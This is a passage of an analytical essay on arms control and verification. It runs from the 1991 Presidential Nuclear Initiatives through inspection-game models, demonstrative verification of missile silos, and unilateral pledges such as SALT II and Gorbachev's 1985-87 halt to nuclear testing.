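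Bush had acted quickly because of the failed coup against Gorbachev in August. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Washington was unsure who had controlled the Soviet arsenal during those days, and less sure who would control it if the country broke up. Bush ordered new proposals in early September and announced them three weeks later. A treaty would probably have taken far longer, since START took about nine years from the opening of talks in June 1982 to the signing in July 1991.

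Corin writes that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest nuclear reductions up to that time. He cites estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University that the American tactical stockpile fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. Handler put the Soviet stockpile at between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991 and the Russian one at 3,590 in 2001. Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the whole US nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, falling faster than at any other time.

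It is less clear that costly signalling brought this about. The US Joint Staff had already concluded that nuclear artillery shells were expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete, and some naval officers wanted the nuclear Tomahawk missiles off their surface ships. Bush himself asked whether cuts could save money, so the US stood to gain from part of what it gave up. But Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and his staff did see a loss, because they thought tactical weapons based abroad were essential for reassuring allies. The Soviet measures also seemed to involve little sacrifice. The Russian parliamentarian Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that Moscow would have scrapped the weapons anyway because they were obsolete.

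Washington and Moscow also trusted each other more than usual before the first announcement. They had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Bush and Gorbachev had signed START only two months earlier. Even so, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior Soviet officials doubted Bush's offer and took some persuading. The prospect of saving money may have helped, as a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. The speed of the reply therefore fits an assurance game between governments that were already fairly confident of each other, and is weak evidence that one-sided sacrifices can win over a hostile rival.

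The way Bush announced his initiatives probably helped make them believable. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in the morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. By contrast, Reagan's officials had dismissed Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing as a publicity stunt, partly because he told Reagan only a day before announcing it. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, conclude that Bush's own willingness to take risks best explains the initiatives. If they are right, the signal may have revealed more about Bush than about the United States under his successors.

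### What the initiatives left open

The two governments had not agreed on any standards for carrying out the pledges, and neither had a right to inspect the other's work. Gottemoeller (2000), a former senior US official on nuclear matters, wrote in *Lopsided Arms Control* that an acquaintance in the Russian navy told her it had taken the warheads off its ships but still required the ships to be nuclear-ready. The acquaintance said the navy also still judged captains by how well their sailors were trained to handle nuclear weapons.

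She replied that the US Navy had dropped such training. He did not believe her, because he could not see why anyone would change procedures without a formal agreement. He still did not believe her when she explained that the Navy had dropped it for budget reasons.

A Russian ship that stays ready for nuclear weapons can take them back from storage fairly easily, so withdrawing them proves less than destroying them, because a state seeking to exploit its rival would give up less. The American navy had gone further than the pledge required, but the Russian navy gave it no credit, because a sacrifice wins no trust if the rival cannot see it.

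The two sides also had no agreed baselines. Corin reports that the United States promised in 1991 to eliminate all its warheads for the Lance missile, which Handler put at 850. Documents released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by the end of the 1997 fiscal year. It had apparently done more than it promised, but outsiders could hardly tell how many of any weapon remained when the starting figure was wrong by more than 300. No precise official count of Soviet tactical weapons in 1991 has appeared in open sources.

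Disputes about Russia's conduct have continued. At a 2000 conference of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty members, Russia said it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained in its commentary *Annual Compliance Report* that Washington's official assessment left out Russian violations. The State Department later found Russia in compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Because there were no agreed definitions or data exchange, the two verdicts might rest on different ideas of what Russia had promised. The withdrawals were real and large, but they provided no reliable way to tell whether the promises still held.

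### A credible cut that Russia still wanted in a treaty

Ten years later, President George W. Bush tried one-sided cuts in the long-range weapons that START covered. On 13 November 2001, with Vladimir Putin beside him in Washington, he said the United States would reduce its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. He saw no need for a treaty, saying that a relationship based on trust did not require "endless hours of arms control discussions".

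Putin welcomed the cuts and said Russia would try to respond in kind, but he wanted a reliable and verifiable agreement in treaty form. He had little reason to doubt that Bush meant to make the reductions, which suited American plans. Russia also had its own reasons to cut. Many experts expected it to keep only 1,000 to 1,500 warheads by the end of the decade, because it could not afford more.

The problem was that the United States could later reverse the cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002) explained that the administration preferred unilateral measures partly because they would let it restore forces quickly if conditions changed. This flexibility helped Washington but could threaten Moscow. The term "operationally deployed" also excluded warheads that the United States had removed from missiles but kept in storage.

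Putin could therefore believe everything Bush said about the planned reductions and still worry about a larger American force ten years later. A costly signal gives a rival evidence about the government that sends it. If that government or its circumstances may change, the rival also needs some assurance that the limit will last.

Bush gave way in early 2002 and agreed to seek a formal agreement that would "outlive both of us". The two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty that year, with the same range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. Putin got a legally binding text but not a detailed system of checks. Critics called the treaty unverifiable and its reductions reversible. Corin describes it as close to Bush's original offer in all but name and legal status.

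A treaty can combine both of Fearon's methods. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that institutions may influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. In the United States, a formal treaty, unlike an informal pledge, needs the Senate's consent. The president has to work politically to win that consent, and the consent makes the treaty a more serious obligation for a successor to set aside.

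### Whether audiences at home can hold a leader to a promise

A leader who cannot get a treaty might use public opinion as a substitute. Suppose the leader of an exploiting state publicly promises restraint, and voters will impose a penalty of *k* if the leader breaks the promise. If the rival believes the promise, keeping it is worth 3 to the leader and breaking it is worth 5 − *k*, so the leader does better by keeping it when *k* is greater than 2.

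This requires a smaller loss than the sacrifice needed to separate the types, which had to leave an exploiting state worse off by more than 4. The rival does not have to know which type it faces, because both will keep their word. A trustworthy leader loses nothing, since voters impose the penalty only for a breach. It is hard to find out whether real voters would impose it.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for audience costs with a survey experiment. He asked Americans about a crisis in which one country invaded another. In some versions the president stayed out from the start, and in others the president threatened to use force and then backed down. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made an empty threat, so audience costs seem to exist in principle.

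*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) argues that audience costs rarely matter much, because leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them and the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. *Audience Costs* (Trachtenberg, 2012) examines a dozen crises between great powers and finds little evidence that these costs were decisive in any of them.

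These findings can be reconciled because Tomz's respondents read a plain account of a threat and a retreat, while real leaders choose vague words and explain their retreats to a divided public. A promise with a number and a date, such as "no more than 1,000 missiles before 2030", should be harder to escape than a general promise of restraint, such as "no unnecessary build-up".

Even a precise promise of restraint may create weaker audience costs than a threat. Research on audience costs is mostly about leaders who threaten force and then fail to use it. A leader who breaks a limit on missiles can say that the country needed protection, and voters worried about a rival may approve. Audience costs would then be smallest in a crisis, when the other side most needs the promise to be kept.

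Voters also have to learn about the breach before they can punish it. If the penalty is 3 and they have only a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected penalty is 1.5, and an exploiting leader will still cheat. The chance of discovery has to exceed two thirds before the leader does better by keeping the promise. Governments that build weapons in secret usually hide them from their own citizens as well as their rivals, so a leader who intends to cheat may have little to fear from voters unless someone outside the government can detect the violation.

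## Checking an assurance from outside, without the other side's consent

Governments can check whether a rival is keeping a promise without its permission. They watch one another with satellites, radio intercepts, seismic stations and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. UNIDIR observes in *Verification Without a Treaty* that states do this constantly, whether or not they have an agreement. Spies, defectors, published budgets and newspapers provide further information.

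How much outsiders can learn this way depends on what the promise covers. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has for long-range missiles, but they rarely show what is inside. UNIDIR cites estimates that the United States had missiles in 400 of its 450 silos in 2025, and that China had loaded only about 30 of some 350 new ones. Even when a silo's hatch is open, it is hard to tell from a satellite image whether it holds a missile. A rival could therefore check a promise to stop digging silos, but would struggle to check one to leave them empty.

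Two weapons may also look alike from outside. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, discuss the American missile-defence bases in Europe, whose launchers derive from a naval model that also fires cruise missiles. Russia suspects that the land version could do the same. Satellites could confirm that it can't if it has a visible feature that rules this out; otherwise, Russian inspectors would have to look inside the launchers.

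Some countries are easier to watch because they publish more. UNIDIR is certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships after the 1991 initiatives, since anyone can follow American military planning and purchases. It is much less confident about Russia, whose planning is more secret.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an outsider watches for a year and finds nothing. Let *v* be the chance, before the watch began, that the rival was breaking its promise, and let *d* be the chance that the watch would detect a violation. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a hidden violation after a clean watch is

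*v*(1 − *d*) / [*v*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *v*]

| Chance of a violation before the watch | After a clean watch, if *d* is 20% | If *d* is 50% | If *d* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

An observer who starts with a 30 per cent suspicion and has good sensors can almost dismiss it after a clean year, but one with poor sensors learns very little. In the harsher assurance game, a trustworthy state needs to be 87.5 per cent sure of its rival. If it starts with a 30 per cent suspicion, a clean result makes it that sure only if *d* is at least two thirds. If it starts at 60 per cent, *d* must be slightly above 90 per cent.

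Watching for longer can make up for weak sensors. If each look has a 20 per cent chance of detecting an existing violation, five independent looks that find nothing would lower a 30 per cent suspicion to about 12 per cent. The looks have to be independent, though. If the rival has moved the work under a roof, more photographs from above will miss it for the same reason.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

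A watch can also make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that, compared with keeping its promise, a violator gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if someone does. Cheating is then worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average, so the violator does no better by cheating when

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a cheat gets 5 instead of 3 if nobody notices, and 1 if discovery leads to mutual arming. *G* and *L* are both 2, so a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the rival responds so weakly that the cheat still gets 2.5, *L* is only 0.5 and the required chance rises to 80 per cent.

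Critics of arms control say the response to violations is usually weak. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). If that is right, better satellites would deter less cheating than their makers hope, because a country that cheated would have little to fear from being caught.

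Weak monitoring may still deter cheating if the penalty is heavy. When *L* is four times *G*, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough, even though a clean record under such monitoring is hardly evidence of compliance. An observer who knows that the rival has much to lose or little to gain from cheating should begin with low suspicion. Russia, for example, still runs the enrichment plants that once produced uranium for its weapons, but has promised to make no more uranium for that purpose. UNIDIR has high confidence that Russia is keeping this promise, because it already has a large military stock.

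False alarms complicate both calculations. Suppose monitoring detects 90 per cent of violations but also raises false alarms against 10 per cent of complying states. An alarm should raise an observer's suspicion from 30 per cent to 79 per cent, but from 5 per cent to only 32 per cent, in which case the accused state is still probably complying. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. If a fraction *f* of complying states suffer the full penalty, the chance of detection must reach (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*) to deter a violation. With equal gains and losses and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, that is 65 per cent instead of 50.

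### When the watcher cannot look everywhere

The chance of detection, treated so far as a fixed number, depends on how a government uses its limited satellite time and analysts and on how a cheat plans around them. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn began the mathematical study of this contest in their work on arms reduction, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013). *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of such problems and treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party chooses its conduct strategically.

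Suppose a watcher can make one close inspection in two months, and its rival can violate once and knows when the inspection has taken place. An undetected violation scores -1 for the watcher and 1 for the rival, a detected one reverses those scores, and compliance scores 0 for both. If the watcher always inspects in the same month, the rival can violate in the other. The watcher's best plan is to inspect in the first month with a probability of one third. The rival's best reply is to violate in the first month with the same probability. If it doesn't, it violates in the second month only if the watcher has already used its inspection. The rival then violates undetected four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and complies the rest of the time.

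The watcher can do better if it announces the odds of an inspection beforehand, but not the dates, and is bound to follow those odds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reports that the other side will then comply for as long as inspections remain. Without that commitment, a watcher that expects compliance is tempted to skip inspections to save money, and the other side knows this. Avenhaus and colleagues call such a commitment "leadership". A government can come close to it by paying in advance for satellite coverage that it cannot easily cancel.

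### Why the watched side may refuse to open up

When outside observation is too weak, a state can ask for access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse. The paper models one state that may arm in secret and another that may respond with war or an arms race, and examines when the two could instead agree on a limit. The agreement is "closed" if the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence and "open" if the other state cooperates with monitoring. A conditional pledge without inspectors is much like a closed agreement.

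Let *r* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *W* what the new weapons would gain the cheat compared with getting caught, *c* the cost of trying, and *S* the total value that both sides get from the agreement and would lose without it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, Coe and Vaynman's condition for a closed agreement is

[*r* + *d*(1 − *r*)]*S* ≥ *rW* − *c*

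The left side is the most that the watcher can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that the secret comes out, either because the watcher detects the programme or because the finished weapons reveal it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. If *S* is 10, *W* is 20 and *c* is 1, a programme with a 20 per cent chance of success requires a 12.5 per cent chance of detection. The required chance of detection rises to 50 per cent when the chance of success is 40 per cent, and to 80 per cent when the chance of success is 50 per cent. An outsider can therefore police limits on warships, which take years to build, far more easily than limits on cyber weapons, which resemble civilian software and can be built without a shipyard.

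When outside observation falls short, cooperation can raise *d*. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the other side was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With enough access, the watcher would learn of a violation as quickly as it would learn of open arming without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by agreeing.

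But inspectors also learn where the defences are weak and where the leader sleeps. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the agreement. If it needs an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but any access that gives more than a 60 per cent chance would make an attack attractive, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

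Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. Most of the obstruction occurred at presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, an agency that concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections threatened the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Their distrust had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

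Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship. They never agreed on armies or air forces, whose reserves of men and aircraft were hard to tell from civilian ones. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would expose how little it had in its stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw the shortage, Britain's promise to defend France against Germany would lose its value.

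Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites could count silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to track because their launchers could drive away at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty became possible when American officials designed narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile plant that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

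The three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block agreements at home mainly because the other side refuses monitoring that would satisfy them. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries negotiate at all, which matters because monitoring cannot save an agreement that one side doesn't want.

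Scholars also disagree over whether any inspection could have cleared Iraq. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that inspectors could never prove that it had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked under a military occupation, and Saddam's government could hardly have granted the same access and survived. The example therefore supports Coe and Vaynman's claims that sufficient inspection was possible and that Iraq could not safely accept it.

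### Nuclear tests

A promise not to test nuclear weapons is among the easier ones to check from outside. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that specialists can usually distinguish from those of an earthquake, and it may leak radioactive gas. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, so its members cannot yet demand the on-site inspections it provides for. But the organisation preparing for the treaty already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. In February 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, said the network could detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly one-thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

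The chance of detection is high for a large nuclear test but may be close to zero for a very small one. A state can also muffle the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A clean record from the monitoring network is therefore strong evidence that nobody has tested a full-sized weapon, but almost no evidence against explosions of a few tonnes.

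The recent accusations concern tests in this lower range. In November 2025 President Donald Trump said Russia and China were testing in secret. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a test in June 2020, preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, and using decoupling to hide them. China denied the accusations. Floyd said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion, but a test of that size could have escaped the network. Other governments cannot verify the American accusation unless they can examine the intelligence behind it.

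When Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, seismic stations could show whether the Soviet Union was still testing, but not whether it was preparing to start again. Reagan's officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had halted tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later. According to Bidgood and Revill, they were wary of any halt without verification provisions. They also believed that Moscow had just finished an unusually large series of tests and so had little to lose by stopping. The United States carried out more than 20 tests while the Soviet halt lasted.

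Washington offered instead to let a Soviet team measure an explosion in Nevada. The two countries eventually visited each other's test sites and held a joint verification experiment in 1988. This helped them ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. A cap is harder to check from a distance than a complete ban, because an outsider has to estimate the size of each explosion as well as detect it.

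### Biological weapons

Seismographs and satellites cannot check for biological weapons in the same way. A laboratory that develops them may need little more space than one that makes vaccines, and it uses much of the same equipment. Even inspectors can miss the work. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

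On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced US biological weapons and limited future work to defence. His science advisers had told him that germs were slow, unreliable in the field and of limited use as a deterrent, and the country had a large nuclear arsenal to fall back on. Giving up so little was a weak sign of goodwill, but it should have made the promise easier to believe, because a government that sees little military value in a weapon has little reason to keep it secretly.

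The United States also tried to show that it had kept the promise. It began destroying its stocks in July 1971, converted the facilities to other uses, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one, which he did. Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers could follow all this in the press. Senior members of the Russian Academy of Sciences later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Some Russian scholars still maintain that the American work continued. Destroying stocks at a known site cannot show that no laboratory exists elsewhere.

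Soviet diplomats nevertheless became more willing to negotiate a separate ban on biological weapons. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Bidgood and Revill write that the two governments had considerably weakened an earlier British draft. Both governments seem to have regarded the convention partly as a step toward nuclear talks that mattered more to them.

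The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but monitoring from outside did not reveal the scale of the programme. The West learned that only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

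When *d* is this low, true and false promises produce much the same evidence. The United States made an honest unilateral renunciation but appears to have had difficulty convincing the Soviet military of it, while the Soviet Union concealed a vast breach of a treaty it had joined.

### Helping outsiders to look

A state that wants its rivals to trust its assurances can help them check those assurances without waiting for a treaty. France did so when it dismantled the plants that had made material for its nuclear weapons and invited observers to watch. UNIDIR judges that the visits gave sufficient assurance. It proposes turning such gestures into a procedure called demonstrative verification, in which a state makes a clear commitment, publishes in advance how it will prove compliance, and relies on evidence that anyone can collect, such as commercial satellite images.

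UNIDIR works through the example of a state that has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. Every six months, it would show the public one empty silo, chosen at random:

1. The state publishes the location of all 300 silos. It also draws up a secret list of 200 empty ones.

2. It computes a code, known as a hash, from each entry on the secret list and publishes the codes. Nobody can work back from a code to a silo, but once the state reveals an entry, anyone can confirm that it matches the code. The state therefore cannot change the list afterwards.

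3. A day before the demonstration, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. UNIDIR suggests the EuroMillions lottery, or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake readings and data from Santiago's public transport.

4. The state reveals both entries, and a further draw decides which silo it will open. Removing a missile takes many hours, so it has no time to empty a loaded silo after the draw.

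5. It leaves the silo open for satellites to photograph, which it would hardly do with a missile inside, or broadcasts the opening live. In the second case, the crew could paint a pattern on the ground for satellites to find later, which would confirm the location.

Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles and lists 50 loaded silos as empty. Each draw then has a 25 per cent chance of choosing a loaded silo. Over five years, or ten draws, the chance of exposure is about 94 per cent. If the state had only five extra missiles, the chance would be about 22 per cent. The procedure is therefore much better at detecting a large violation than a small one.

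A more careful cheat could list 50 of its 150 empty silos twice and leave the loaded ones off the list. The state reveals two entries at each draw partly to guard against this, but UNIDIR concedes that two entries are unlikely to expose a duplicate. Here, the chance that both name the same silo is about one in 400. Revealing more entries each time would make a duplicate easier to catch, but an enemy would also learn which silos it need not attack, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off on a small scale.

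UNIDIR suggests a simpler method for warheads in storage. A state could place concrete blocks or shipping containers in front of the bunker doors, fitted if necessary with metal reflectors that show up in radar satellite images. If these barriers haven't been moved, the warheads are probably still inside. This could help in a crisis, when a rival wants to know within days whether the other side is preparing its weapons. UNIDIR proposes field experiments to test how small a movement the satellites can detect.

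These methods work only if outsiders can observe the thing in dispute. In January 2019 Russia tried to rebut an American charge that its 9M729 cruise missile broke the INF Treaty. The treaty's ban covered ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Russian defence ministry showed the missile to foreign military attachés near Moscow and said its range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, objecting that displaying a missile does not show its range. The United States left the treaty that August.

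The objection was sound because Russia could have staged the same display whether the missile's range was 480 kilometres or 2,000. The event should therefore not have changed an observer's estimate of the range. UNIDIR refers to the episode when it warns that voluntary measures can be challenged when the state taking them also decides what to show. The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what would count as proof.

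Acton and colleagues propose a better demonstration to address Russia's worry that American interceptors in Europe could stop its long-range missiles. The United States would invite Russia to watch flight tests near Hawaii from a ship on the high seas and measure the interceptors' top speed with its own instruments. The top speed is the one number relevant to this worry, and Acton and colleagues judge that knowing it would not meaningfully help Russia defeat the defences.

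## Keeping to terms that the other side has rejected

A flight test or an open silo gives a rival evidence about one weapon on one day. A government that promises to respect a limit for years also needs a reason to keep its promise. That reason can be fear that the other side would otherwise stop restraining itself, even if that side has refused to sign anything.

Suppose two states with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier face the same choice every period. Each does not arm until it learns that the other has cheated, and then it arms permanently. It learns of a violation after a detection lag of *k* periods. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a state cares about the future. When δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next period is worth nine tenths as much as the same payoff now.

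A state that always keeps the limit gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. A state that cheats gets 5 for *k* periods and 1 from then on, which is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays when 3 is at least 5 − 4δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½

When δ is 0.9, δᵏ is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so a state will keep the limit if its rival would discover a violation within six periods, but not if discovery would take seven. A less patient state, with δ at 0.8, will keep the limit only if the lag is three periods or less. With δ at 0.95, the lag can be as long as 13 periods.

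This does not require a signed agreement. Each state keeps the limit because it expects the other to respond to a violation. By making a conditional pledge, a state announces its response in advance and shows its rival which limit to watch. The rival needs to know the limit because mutual arming is also stable in the repeated game, and two states that would both prefer restraint still have to settle on the same limit.

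The calculation assumes that every violation is detected after the lag and that retaliation never ends. The table gives the longest tolerable lag when one thing changes at a time and δ stays at 0.9.

| Change | Longest lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| The rival forgives a cheat after ten periods of arming | 4 |
| One violation in four never comes to light | 3 |
| Each period brings a 10 per cent chance that the arrangement collapses anyway | 3 |
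| Mutual restraint is worth 2 instead of 3 | 2 |

A fixed end date does more damage, because neither side can punish a violation discovered after the agreement ends. Each side therefore expects the other to cheat near the end, so neither has much to lose by cheating a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first day. An open-ended pledge, or one with a real chance of renewal, avoids this.

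Treaties can improve several of these numbers. Inspections and data exchanges shorten the lag and leave fewer violations hidden, and a notice period makes a sudden collapse less likely. A government that keeps to terms its rival has rejected has to do without most of this help, though an existing text may provide some of it. The amount of help available from such a text differed widely across four cases: the SALT II treaty of 1979, the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985, Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles after the INF Treaty ended, and its pledge to stay within New START's limits.

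| | SALT II, 1979–86 | Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Russian missile moratorium, 2019–25 | New START limits, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Agreed, with some disputes | Simple: no nuclear explosions | In dispute from the start | In the expired text |
| Baseline data | Exchanged at signing | Zero | None | Last Russian figures from September 2022 |
| Access | None | None | Offered, never arranged | None |
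| Forum for disputes | A commission dating from 1972 | None | None | None |
| Promised notice of ending | None | End dates, extended several times | None | A one-year term in Putin's offer, nothing in the later pledge |

### SALT II without ratification

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate then refused to ratify the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Carter said the United States would keep to the terms anyway if the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he adopted much the same policy.

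The two governments had finished negotiating the treaty before one of them drew back, so their informal pledges were unusually well supported. They had agreed how to count missiles with several warheads and had declared how many weapons each held. A joint commission from an earlier agreement still met to discuss complaints. Neither side had inspectors, but the negotiators had designed most of the treaty's limits so that satellites could check them.

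The pledges did more to preserve existing limits than to bring about cuts. At the signing, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 missile launchers and bombers. The treaty would have required it to cut that number to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but Moscow never did because the treaty had not entered into force.

The United States gave up some weapons to stay within the treaty's limits. In 1985 a new submarine would have put it over one of them, so Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older submarine. By then he was also accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and he said the Soviet Union had tested two. The Soviet government replied that the second was a permitted update of an old design.

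Reagan announced in May 1986 that the treaty would no longer constrain American decisions. In November the Air Force equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles, which put the United States over the limit. The pledge had probably held the country back a little, since it exceeded the limit within six months of dropping the pledge. But it went over by only one bomber, which suggests that for most of those years the limits had been close to what the Pentagon planned to have.

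Washington had complained of Soviet breaches for years before it acted. This fits the National Institute for Public Policy's argument that the United States keeps observing agreements after its opponents have stopped. A cheat gains as much from the time a rival spends arguing about a violation as from the time before the rival finds out. The lag in the formula should therefore run from the violation to the response. A government that detects cheating within one period but takes six more to react has a lag of seven, which is too long when δ is 0.9.

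### Nineteen months without Soviet tests

Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing had fewer agreed arrangements for checking compliance than SALT II, but it also needed fewer. A complete halt requires no counting rules and has a baseline of zero, and seismic stations abroad could detect all but the smallest explosions.

In a letter to Reagan on 10 June 1985, Gorbachev proposed that both countries stop nuclear testing. The next month, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop alone. The United States kept testing, but he renewed the Soviet halt in January, May and August 1986 and in January 1987. It lasted 19 months, until an American test in February 1987.

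A state that holds back alone gets nothing in a period when arming would have earned it 1, so such patience needs explaining. Gorbachev may have held back in the hope of a later agreement. If a period is three months and δ is 0.9, a state would lose about 4.7 by holding back alone for six periods, and would gain about 10.6 if the other side then held back permanently. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 44 per cent. If Gorbachev thought his chances were lower, he would have continued only if the Soviet Union lost less by holding back than the model assumes.

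Washington thought Moscow gave up little by stopping, and Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Bidgood and Revill point to the timing of the two countries' weapons programmes. The United States was in the middle of a build-up that Reagan had announced in 1981, including a new bomber, a new land-based missile and more cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet programme had slowed, and only one new long-range missile programme began in the whole decade.

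Some American officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hinder the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They had some reason to, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons. A side that would lose much more than the other from an equal halt can reject it without doubting the other's word.

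In December 1985, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons for as long as it relied on them to deter attack. After that, even perfect proof of Soviet compliance would not have produced a joint halt to testing, because lack of proof was only one of the American objections.

Reagan's counteroffer, the invitation to Nevada, concerned a different, smaller limit. The two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1970s but ratified neither, and Reagan wanted better ways to check compliance with them. His officials rushed out the invitation just before Gorbachev's public announcement. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed it as a distraction. Each government had made a serious proposal in a way that led the other to treat it as propaganda.

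The smaller proposal eventually succeeded. Experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to start full negotiations on testing. The joint experiment and the ratification of both treaties followed. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject. They cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argued that the Soviet Union began to wear down Western distrust by persisting despite American refusals. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman reached a similar view, though they saw the effect more among the American public and allied governments than among Reagan's officials.

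A conditional pledge gives a rival a reason to hold back because the rival will lose something if it doesn't. Gorbachev kept renewing the Soviet halt on testing while the United States continued to test, which made his sacrifice more convincing but weakened the condition. Washington learned that it could test and still benefit from Soviet restraint.

The US government may well have been right that the Soviet Union gave up little in the first few months of its pledge not to test. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, soon after the American test that ended the halt, which suggests that it still had tests to run. By then, the pledge was probably preventing tests that Soviet weapon designers wanted.

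### Intermediate-range missiles after the INF Treaty

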